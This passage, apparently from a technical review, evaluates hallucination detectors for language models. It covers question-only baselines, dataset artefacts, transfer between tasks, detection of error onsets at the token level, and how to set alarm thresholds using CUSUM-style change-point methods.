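| ParaRel, familiar topics | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, all questions | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.12 |
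| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| Explain, familiar topics | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

The probe lost accuracy on every harder version, most of all on ParaRel, so part of its original score came from shortcuts. But it outperformed the question-only classifier throughout, which suggests that some of the signal comes from the model. The pattern was much the same for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where the probe's score on ParaRel fell from 0.899 to 0.687.

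The difference grew on three of the four datasets, and Seo and colleagues conclude that a probe relies more on the model's own knowledge when shortcuts are unavailable. A simpler explanation is that a probe has less room to improve on a baseline of 0.83 than on one of 0.58.

The subtraction is also approximate. If a model often gets film questions wrong, both its hidden states and the wording of a film question will predict errors, and the method attributes all of that shared information to the question, which can understate the probe's contribution. But the small embedding model may miss clues that a larger one would detect, which would make the probe look better than it is.

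### One-word answers

Seo and colleagues also measured how often preambles interfere with a monitor that reads the first generated token. The Explain dataset, fourth in the table, contains questions that ask for a description of a named person or thing. When they asked Llama 3 8B its 2,152 test questions normally, the most likely first token belonged to the name in the question in 84.5 percent of cases. When they told the model to answer in one word, the share fell to 12.1 percent.

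One of their examples is a request to explain *Breaking Dawn*. Under the normal prompt, the model tends to start by repeating the title. Under the one-word prompt, its most likely first token is "Tw", the start of *Twilight*, the series the book belongs to. A model can copy a title that wasn't in its training data, so only the "Tw" response depends on what the model has learned about the book.

To turn this into a detector, they averaged the highest probabilities at the first answer token, using training data to choose how many to include. The table gives the AUROC on the harder versions of the datasets.

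| Dataset | Confidence, normal prompt | Confidence, one-word prompt | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.732 |
| Mintaka | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| Explain | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 |

The one-word prompt improved the signal on all four datasets, and it slightly outperformed the probe on the three with short answers. This makes sense because a list of probabilities at one position can hold little information about the topic for a classifier to exploit. The signal remained weak on Explain. A one-word reply also can't replace the description the user asked for, so a service would have to run the model a second time to get the signal.

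### Answers prepared in advance

The answers in a dataset can also reveal its labels. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) are mainly concerned about datasets whose prompts already contain a correct answer and a wrong one prepared in advance. A detector tested on these datasets may respond to differences in wording, which would not help it recognise a model's own mistakes.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of them on 11 other models. As a control, they used a score based only on the words in the prepared answers. The table compares this score with two probes. SAPLMA reads one layer at the last token of the response, and DRIFT, their own method, reads the differences between four upper layers. It is unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector, which is also called DRIFT.

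| Dataset | Answers in the prompt | Text only | DRIFT (*PARALLAX*) | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal questions | yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu | yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | no | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The clearest evidence of an artefact comes from HaluEval. When the model wrote its own responses to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Other methods that did well on HaluEval also did much worse on RAGTruth. HaMI, which is trained on several sampled responses, dropped from 0.86 to 0.46, and a classifier that uses only token probabilities dropped from 0.87 to 0.52. Many of the older methods were close to chance on both datasets.

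The exact figures should be treated with caution. The paper gives DRIFT's score on HaluEval as 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64 in different places. The formula for the text-only control gives one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how the control ranks the right answer against the wrong one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of the artefact, although the control scored 0.77 on it.

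*PARALLAX* also concludes that no method gets past 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its own results include a score of 0.78. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues also report 0.78 on RAGTruth, using SAPLMA with Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model write new responses and used GPT-4o-mini to label them, whereas *PARALLAX* used the human labels.

Sample size may matter just as much. *PARALLAX* used 500 RAGTruth responses and set aside 100 for testing, about 30 of them in the smaller class. With a test set that small, random guessing would produce an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95 percent of cases. The study is therefore weak evidence for a limit on RAGTruth, though it is good evidence that prepared answers can inflate scores.

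### Detector speed

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also timed the methods on TruthfulQA. The classifier based on token probabilities took 2 milliseconds per response and had an AUROC of 0.615. SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds and scored 0.751, while DRIFT took 1,191 milliseconds and scored 0.729. At 10 milliseconds a token, a model would write about 11 tokens while SAPLMA was running.

These times don't include extracting the hidden states, which took another 9.6 milliseconds per prompt after the model had loaded. Every method also read the whole response, so the figures don't show how soon a monitor could raise an alarm. The paper recommends the 2-millisecond classifier for live monitoring, but it did worse than the text-only control, which scored 0.69 on the same dataset.

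The 111 milliseconds is probably due more to the software than to the method. A linear probe on one layer needs only a few thousand multiplications, which a modern processor completes in a tiny fraction of that time. Li and colleagues' version of SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter model as input, took 0.76 milliseconds per response once those states were available.

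### Changes in ranking between tasks

Even on a clean test set, a result may apply to only one kind of task. Li and colleagues ran the same detectors on question answering, code, tool use and other tasks. The table gives the AUROC of five of these detectors on complete responses from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | Code | Tool use | Multilingual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
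| PRISM | hidden states after an added prompt | 0.820 | 0.678 | 0.875 | 0.614 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states | 0.810 | 0.712 | 0.932 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.832 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT | similarity of sampled answers | 0.729 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| EigenScore | hidden states of sampled answers | 0.620 | 0.721 | 0.622 | 0.530 |

PRISM ranked first of 17 entries on question answering but twelfth on multilingual reading. EigenScore ranked fourteenth on question answering and first on code. The rankings shifted between tasks even though Li and colleagues trained the supervised detectors, including PRISM and SAPLMA, on examples from each dataset they tested.

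Some of the variation in scores is noise. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has only 164 problems, and the test used a fifth of them, so EigenScore's lead of 0.01 over SAPLMA on code is too small to be meaningful. Scores also depend on the model, since EigenScore fell to 0.537 on code with Qwen3 14B. But the gap of 0.31 between SAPLMA and EigenScore on tool use is large, and so is PRISM's drop of 0.21 between question answering and multilingual reading. A team that chose a detector by its results on trivia could easily pick the wrong one for another task.

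### Does transfer answer the objection?

The main reply to these doubts is that some detectors also work on datasets they were not trained on. Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude from their transfer scores that a team can use one detector on varied questions without retraining it.

As the film and geography example shows, a detector can transfer between trivia sets while relying only on the topic of the question. If a second trivia set has the same two topics, and the model is just as weak on films, the topic-only detector scores 0.80 again. If the model gets 20 percent of the film questions and 80 percent of the geography questions wrong in a third set, the same detector scores 0.20, far worse than guessing. Three of Bhatnagar and colleagues' four datasets, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, ask for short facts about people, places and works, so a model's weak topics are likely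 to be similar in all three. MMLU-Pro is a better test because it consists of multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects. Even with MMLU-Pro, measuring how much of the transfer comes from the questions would require testing a text-only detector across the same datasets.

Changing the prompt is an even weaker test. *HACK* reports similar results after GPT-4o reworded one of its prompts, but the questions stayed the same, so any shortcut in them would still have been there.

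Transfer is much worse between subjects that have little in common. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The subjects were trivia, legal cases, financial news, school science, moral judgements and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when they trained and tested on the same subject, and 0.563 when the subjects differed.

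This test may be too strict. The financial task asks whether a piece of news is positive or negative, and the code task asks whether a program has a security flaw. Errors on these tasks have little to do with missing facts, and the answer formats differ from those of trivia questions. A detector could therefore fail to transfer to them even if it measured whether a model knew a fact. Still, the result shows that a neuron-based detector trained on trivia will not work on everything a user asks.

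The way a dataset was built can also make transfer look better than it is. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes detectors trained on RAGTruth that use a second model to read a response. On HaluEval, they scored 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. For three of the four second models, the question-answering score was higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. This may be because the detectors respond to wording as well as to whether a passage supports an answer. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on purpose, and *PARALLAX* found that their wording alone was almost enough to predict the labels.

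*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) examines the direction in hidden-state space that separates right answers from wrong ones. This direction was largely the same across topics within one dataset but nearly perpendicular between datasets. So the probes were probably not just recognising topics, but they could still have learned something specific to a type of error or to how each dataset was made. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

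The choice of score can also mislead. *HalluScan* (2026) measured transfer with F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Thresholds set on error-prone subjects scored 0.82 to 0.85 on other error-prone subjects but only 0.06 on commonsense questions, where 2.5 percent of answers were wrong. Flagging every commonsense answer would have scored 0.05, and flagging every answer in the science set, where 93 percent were wrong, would have scored 0.96. F1 depends so heavily on the error rate that it is a poor measure of transfer, a problem AUROC avoids.

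The best evidence against the objection so far is Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' transfer test, because it tested the probe and a text-only method under the same change of subject. The probe still did better on birth years and cities, though a stronger text-only method might have narrowed the gap.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The strictest way to remove the influence of the question is to hold it fixed. A researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions that produced both right and wrong answers, and compares only answers to the same question. A detector that uses only the prompt then scores exactly 0.5, so a higher score must come from the generated tokens. Akarlar's prompt about the capital of Myanmar would qualify for this test.

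But this test leaves out questions a model always gets wrong, and these are common. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers per question from four models. When all three answers were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave the same wrong answer at least twice 59 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. One model answered all three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball.

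Repeated errors are also harder to detect. For these two models, a detector that measured disagreement among the three answers scored 0.40 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.84 to 0.95 on errors that varied. Part of that gap is circular, because Darshan and colleagues used agreement between answers both to define the two groups and to score them. When they kept the groups but measured the variety of words or meanings in the full responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 across the four models, though it remained for every model and dataset.

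The question does not fully determine which kind of error occurs. The study included two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in the words of an answer over many passes instead of writing from left to right. There were 347 questions that both models failed. In 181 of them, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened in only 17. Dream's sampling may just be more random, but even then a detector that reads only the question would miss this difference between the models.

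### Controls for an early detector

Anyone building or judging an early detector can check for these problems with six controls:

1. Run a question-only baseline. Train a text classifier on the questions, with the same labels and the same split between training and test data, and report its AUROC next to the detector's. Check length separately. Lee and colleagues found that answer length alone scored 0.51 to 0.61 on their datasets, far below their probes' average of 0.95.
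2. Split the data by topic, so that all film questions are in either the training set or the test set. If the test set has several topics, calculate the AUROC within each one too, since a topic-only detector scores 0.5 there.
3. Sample several answers per question and compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Report repeated errors separately, because this comparison excludes them.
4. Shuffle the training labels within each topic and retrain the detector. This keeps each topic's error rate but removes any other link between a question and its label. In the film and geography example, the retrained detector could still reach 0.80, so only a score above that would show that the original had learned more than the topic. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels instead, which brings any detector to about 0.5 and can't reveal a shortcut.
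5. Use errors that the monitored model made itself in response to ordinary prompts. Prepared wrong answers can differ in style from right ones, and mismatched questions, like those in the EigenTrack tests, give the label away before the model writes anything.
6. Test the detector on a second domain with a different kind of task, such as document summaries for a detector trained on trivia. Test the question-only baseline on the same domain, and retrain neither of them. If the detector's lead over the baseline disappears, the team needs labelled examples from the new domain before relying on its alarms.

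## Finding errors that begin late in a long answer

A 700-word biography might give the right birthplace in its first sentence and the wrong date for a prize in its fourth paragraph. The opening can indicate how much information the model has about the person, but the date is not yet determined at that point, and another run of the same prompt might never mention the prize. High confidence in the first answer token is therefore weak evidence that a date several hundred tokens later is correct.

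Most long answers also probably contain an error, because they make so many claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, counted about 64 checkable claims in the average long answer from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. If each claim independently had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 percent, of the answers would contain an error. A monitor could flag every answer and nearly always be right without helping anyone find the mistake. A more useful monitor would detect whether an error has just begun.

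Detectors also perform worse when judging a long answer as a whole. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) tested several detectors on finished answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. It counted an answer as wrong if at least 10 percent of its checked names, dates and other details lacked support. For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA but only 0.63 on the long answers. Detectors that combined evidence from every token reached 0.74 on the long answers.

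Errors often come late in a response. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that unsupported passages in RAGTruth, the collection of responses based on supplied documents, clustered towards the end of summaries and answers to questions. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports the same pattern in summaries of around 800 words.

Errors also become more common toward the end of a sentence. *Hallu Entity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labelled 18,785 words and short phrases in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. The error rate was 9 percent in the first six words of a sentence, 25 percent in the middle and 36 percent in the last six words. This is probably because sentences tend to open with a subject already mentioned and end with new details.

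### Labels for individual tokens

To test whether a detector notices the start of an error, researchers need to label every token 1 if it belongs to a wrong or unsupported passage and 0 otherwise. An unbroken run of tokens labeled 1 is a span, and its first token is the onset. In the Eiffel Tower sample, "Auguste" and "Rodin" would get a 1 and the other 29 tokens a 0.

Much of this work relies on the RAGTruth dataset. Niu and colleagues gave the same 2,965 tasks to six models from 2023. Each task was to answer an everyday question from retrieved passages, summarise a news article, or describe a business from structured data and customer reviews. Human annotators checked all 17,790 responses and marked any unsupported text. They found it in about 30 percent of the answers and summaries and in 69 percent of the business descriptions.

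Two people labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8 percent on which spans were hallucinated. It is therefore less certain where an error is than whether there is one, which is a problem for measuring detection delay in tokens.

The choice of span can shift the onset of an error, as an example from the corpus shows. A source passage recommends a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32, and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. One model advised an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked that whole phrase. But its first seven words agree with the source, and the conflict appears only at "best", the tenth word. A detector that flagged the error at "best" would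 have reacted immediately, but its delay measured from the labels would be nine words.

The annotators also marked statements that may be true but are not in the source, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. They did the same when a model treated an empty data field as a "no". Niu and colleagues tagged both kinds so that other researchers can exclude them. The age of the models is harder to correct for, since newer models may make different errors. Researchers still use RAGTruth, though not always to locate errors. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, scores only whole answers.

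### The first wrong token

Entropy was the most effective signal that Snel and Oh tested on responses from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. It reached an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span, but none of their signals did much better than guessing for later tokens.

The signal fades quickly because a wrong first name makes the surname easy to predict, as in the Eiffel Tower sample. If four first names are equally likely after "its builder was", the entropy is 2 bits, but it may fall to 0.24 bits once the model has written "Auguste".

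Entropy at the onset can't show whether the model will pick the right name, because the model computes the probabilities before it picks. In the same calculation, the entropy is 2 bits whether the model goes on to pick the wrong "Auguste" or the right "Gustave". High entropy marks a place where an error could easily happen, and correct text has many such places. This may be why Yeh and colleagues found that scores based on individual token probabilities flagged too many correct details in their biographies.

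The AUROC of 0.8 also pools tokens from all the responses. Snel and Oh calculated it within each response too, which is closer to how a live monitor works. The average still dropped after the first token, but the first token's score varied widely between responses. The onset stands out clearly from the surrounding text in some responses, but an entropy-based monitor would miss it in others. Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states might provide a stronger signal.

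### Invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used hidden states to look for false details in long answers. They concentrated on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. They produced the labels in four steps:

1. Open models answered prompts about people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible.
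2. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence.
3. Claude labelled each entity as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
4. Each token took the label of its entity. Tokens outside any entity counted as correct.

A person who checked 50 of the entities agreed with Claude on 84 percent of them. In another check, the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities.

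Those false flags matter most when errors are rare. In Yeh and colleagues' biographies, 15 percent of the labelled items were wrong. At that rate, Claude would flag about 12 real errors and 13 correct items out of every 100, so more than half of the "hallucinated" labels would be mistaken. The share is probably lower in the actual dataset because the prompts encouraged errors.

The simplest detector was a linear probe that read one layer near the end of the model. It gave each token a risk p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the token's hidden state at that layer, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score was the highest p among its tokens.

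Early in training, the probe learned from the label of every token. Later, it learned only from the highest-scoring token in each entity. This helps because a labelled span is often longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", only the last token, "02", may be wrong, so the probe should not have to flag "born".

A second version also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model. These improved detection but could change what the model wrote, so the researchers tested penalties that limit such changes. The table gives results on long factual answers. Recall is the share of hallucinated entities caught at a threshold that also flags 10 percent of the supported ones.

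| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Recall | Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes' advantage over entropy was much larger on long answers than on short ones. On TriviaQA, entropy scored 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. On long answers about medicine, a subject held out of training, entropy fell to about 0.65 for both models, while the linear probe stayed at 0.86 to 0.87.

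Probes for long answers also need long answers in their training data. Those trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia.

A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is high for text this dense, because an answer with 60 supported entities would set off six false alarms on average. Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough for production. In a test on short factual questions, they stopped the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. They found that reducing errors meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers.

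It is also unclear what the probes detect. A probe trained on one model could find errors in text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so the signal can't depend mainly on the writing model's uncertainty. The model that reads the text may recognise real entities, or the probe may have learned which kinds of detail are often false. In Yeh and colleagues' biographies, 36 percent of the numbers were wrong, compared with only 13 percent of the words in people's names. A baseline using only entity type would help separate these explanations.

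The test also differed from live use because it supplied the boundaries of each entity, which a monitor has to find itself. Prasad and colleagues trained two probes on Gemma, one to find each entity and one to judge it. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 when the labels supplied the boundaries. In live generation, with boundaries from the first probe and a fixed threshold, 85 percent of the alarms were correct, but the system caught only 56 percent of the errors.

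The two results can't show how much having to find the boundaries reduced accuracy, because AUROC covers all thresholds and the researchers also trained the model further between the two results. The second probe also processes the whole entity before classifying it, so it flags a false name after the last token rather than at the first.

### An alarm within 1.2 tokens

The shortest delay, an average of 1.2 tokens with Llama 3 8B, comes from *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, published in August 2026. Its detector measures how much the direction of the hidden state changes between neighbouring layers:

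δ = 1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, and δ is 0 when the hidden states of two neighbouring layers point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. A small network gives each token a risk score based on these values, a summary of all the layers, and the change in that summary since the previous token.

Of the tokens the detector flagged, 71.8 percent belonged to false entities (its precision). It flagged 68.4 percent of all the tokens in false entities (its recall). An average delay can look short if it leaves out errors that never trigger an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports delays of 11 to 13 tokens on RAGTruth for the errors that the best detectors caught, but the texts, labels and false-alarm limits are too different for a direct comparison.

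*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* states that its token-level results depend on how annotators marked the entities. The tests capped responses at 256 tokens, and the paper lists long documents and chains of reasoning as unverified, so the 1.2-token delay may not apply to an error in the fourth paragraph of a long answer. The paper also notes that anyone who uses the detector to stop a model would have to monitor false interruptions and the overhead of restarting.

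On TruthfulQA, the detector's AUROC for whole answers was 0.755, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy, but the test set contained only about 123 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the detector lost less than 3.5 percentage points when moved to other models and datasets, but one of the paper's own results shows a loss of 4.3.

### Token, entity and response scores

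These studies differ in what they count as one item. The table also includes *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, in which Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to mark errors in finished maths solutions.

| Item scored | Study | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a span | Snel and Oh | RAGTruth | AUROC near 0.8 |
| Later token of a span | Snel and Oh | RAGTruth | AUROC slightly above 0.5 |
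| Token | *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* | answers of up to 256 tokens | precision 72%, recall 68% |
| Token | Min and colleagues | maths solutions (Math-500) | F1 of 64–65% |
| Entity | Obeso and colleagues | long factual answers | AUROC 0.85–0.90 |
| Whole answer | Fujikawa and Sato | long factual answers | AUROC 0.74–0.78 for the two best methods |

A detector's score can depend heavily on whether tokens or entities are counted. In an invented example, an answer has 500 tokens and 50 entities, one of which is a false date five tokens long. The detector flags one token of the date and two tokens of a correct name.

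| Item scored | Errors flagged | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 495 (0.4%) |
| Entity | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 49 (2%) |
| Whole answer | 1 of 1 (100%) | none, since the answer contains an error |

The detector's output is identical in all three rows, but its recall ranges from 20 to 100 percent. The same thing happened with a Llama 2 model that Niu and colleagues trained to find hallucinations in RAGTruth. Its F1 was 78.7 percent for whole responses but 52.7 percent for the marked text.

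An average over all tokens can also hide a useful signal at the start of an error. If every span has seven tokens, and a detector's AUROC is 0.80 for the first and 0.52 for each of the other six, its AUROC over all span tokens is (0.80 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56. The detector would look nearly useless even though it often responds when an error begins.

Min and colleagues calculated their F1 only on solutions that contained an error and reported correct solutions separately. False alarms in correct solutions therefore don't lower the F1, although they would bother users of a live service.

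### Warning signs before an error begins

A warning before an error begins can mean either that the answer will probably contain an error somewhere or that one is about to begin. The evidence for the first kind of warning is much stronger. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' test on multiple-choice questions, most of the signal was available after 5 percent of the answer. But each label covered a whole answer, so a high score at that point could not show where the error would be.

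The reasons why long answers go wrong affect which kind of warning is possible. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers three:

- Earlier errors may lead to later ones. A monitor could then treat the first error as a warning about the rest of the answer.
- The growing text may become harder for the model to keep consistent. The risk would then rise with length, whatever the subject.
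- The model may run out of facts it knows well and turn to less certain ones. A probe on the prompt might then predict that the answer will go wrong, but not which detail will be false.

A word's position in its sentence is a rough guide to whether it is wrong. In Yeh and colleagues' biographies, the last six words of a sentence were four times as likely to be wrong as the first six. But a monitor that relied on position would also flag the ends of correct sentences. The labels of the preceding tokens add little. In RAGTruth, an error begins after only about 0.4 percent of correct tokens, and Itkin found that looking back two to four tokens instead of one barely improved the prediction of the next label.

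The best-supported local warning is the entropy that Snel and Oh measured at the onset of a hallucinated span. It is available before the model picks the first wrong token, so a service could in principle withhold that token, such as "Auguste". Snel and Oh did not test whether the tokens before a span predict it, which they list as a limitation.

To find an earlier warning, researchers would need two comparisons. The first is between tokens shortly before an error and other tokens in the same answer, which removes any general risk that raises every score in that answer. The second is between tokens before a false detail and tokens before a correct detail of the same type. This is needed because words like "its builder was" precede a name whether the name is right or wrong. If a detector's score rises as much before "Gustave" as before "Auguste", the detector has only predicted that a name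 is coming.

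## Setting the alarm: missed errors, false alarms and delay

A live monitor needs a single alarm threshold. AUROC, the main score in Li and colleagues' benchmark, doesn't show how many errors a detector will catch at that threshold.

### Errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate

Converting an AUROC into recall requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that right and wrong answers both have normally distributed (bell-shaped) scores with the same spread, and that wrong answers score higher on average. For an AUROC of 0.87 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the calculation has three steps:

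1. Find the distance *d* between the two averages, in standard deviations. The formula is AUROC = Φ(d / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Φ(1.126) is 0.87, so d = 1.126 × √2 = 1.59.
2. Place the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average right answer, because 5 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point.
3. Find the recall. The threshold is 1.645 − 1.59, or about 0.05, standard deviations above the average wrong answer, so 48 percent of wrong answers score higher.

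Gabriel and Wang reported an average AUROC of 0.82 for first-token confidence, which corresponds to a *d* of 1.29 and a recall of 36 percent. The table applies the same calculation to an invented batch of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Errors caught, AUROC 0.82 | Errors caught, AUROC 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| 5% | 45 | 36 | 48 |
| 10% | 90 | 51 | 62 |
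| 20% | 180 | 67 | 77 |

At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, only about half of the better detector's alarms flag actual errors. Catching 90 of the 100 errors at that rate would require an AUROC of 0.98. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the better detector would catch about 5 of them and still raise about 50 false alarms.

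Real scores are not exactly normal, but the approximation can be close. Obeso and colleagues measured recall at a 10 percent false-alarm rate, and the formula is within about three percentage points of the measured values for their four probes on long answers. It is less reliable for other detectors. On the larger model, entropy caught 30 percent of the errors and semantic entropy caught 39 percent, although both had the same AUROC. A team should therefore measure recall at its own threshold and use the formula only for a rough estimate.

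### False alarms over many tokens

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each correct token has a 1 percent chance of triggering one, independently of the others. A correct response of 120 tokens then has a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rate of about 0.00008 per token, or one false alarm in 12,000 tokens. Itkin gives a rounded figure of 0.0001 for responses of this length.

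In practice, flagged tokens tend to come in groups, because neighbouring tokens have similar scores. If they always came in runs of ten, a rate of 1 percent per token would mean an average of 0.12 runs per response, and only about 11 percent of correct responses would contain one. Converting a per-token rate into a per-response rate therefore requires knowing how the flags cluster. A "1 percent false-alarm rate" in a paper could describe a monitor that rarely interrupts correct responses or one that interrupts most of them.

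### The onset as a change point

Itkin applies quickest change detection, a branch of statistics long used in quality control, to detecting when a hallucination starts. The method assumes that measurements follow one pattern until an unknown moment and a different pattern afterwards. The detector has to react soon after the change without raising too many false alarms before it.

Itkin fitted a two-state chain to the human labels in RAGTruth to describe how text switches between correct and wrong. The probability that the next token is wrong is about 0.004 after a correct token and 0.907 after a wrong one. Wrong passages therefore last an average of 1 / (1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens, which gives a detector time to combine evidence from several tokens.

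The standard way to combine it is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + evidence), where evidence = ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

Here x stands for the measurements at the current token, p₁(x) is their probability in a wrong passage, and p₀(x) is their probability in correct text. Evidence of +2.4 means the measurements are 11 times as likely in a wrong passage as in correct text, and negative evidence means they are more likely in correct text. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. If the probabilities are exact, a threshold of ln(100), or 4.6, gives an average of at least 100 correct tokens between false alarms. This is a classical result, which *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) also derives.

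In this invented example, a response says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and then adds, "It was a gift from Vienna."

| Token | Correct? | Evidence | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | yes | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| . | yes | −1.3 | 0 |
| It | yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| was | yes | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| a | no | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| gift | no | +1.8 | 2.7 |
| from | no | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| Vienna | no | +2.4 | 4.9 (alarm) |

No single token provides 4.6 units of evidence, but S crosses the threshold at "Vienna", three tokens after the onset. Without the floor at zero, S would keep falling during a long correct passage, and the next error would have to make up the whole deficit before it could trigger an alarm.

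In 1971 Gary Lorden derived a lower limit on the average delay of any such detector. If each wrong token provides D units of evidence on average, and the detector may raise one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, the delay is at least about ln(100) / D. Itkin estimates D at 3.5 for the measurements in the study, which gives a minimum delay of about 4.6 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The formula is exact only as false alarms become very rare. The minimum also depends on what the detector measures, so it does not conflict with the 1.2-token delay reported in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, whose detector uses hidden states.

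### Measured delays and missed errors

Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, of which 943 contained an error. Each detector received 33 measurements per token, including text statistics, the writing model's token probabilities, and another model's judgement of whether one text supports another. Itkin set the thresholds to allow one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

| Detector | Average delay for caught errors | Recall |
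|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent, with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Lorden's bound | 1.3 tokens | not applicable |

The recurrent detector with CUSUM is the fastest, but it misses three-quarters of the errors. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Wrong passages average about 11 tokens, so even with a delay of 11.5 tokens, the alarm would often come after the passage has ended.

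The false-alarm limit is also less strict than it sounds. The correct responses average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means about 1.2 per correct response, which few services could accept.

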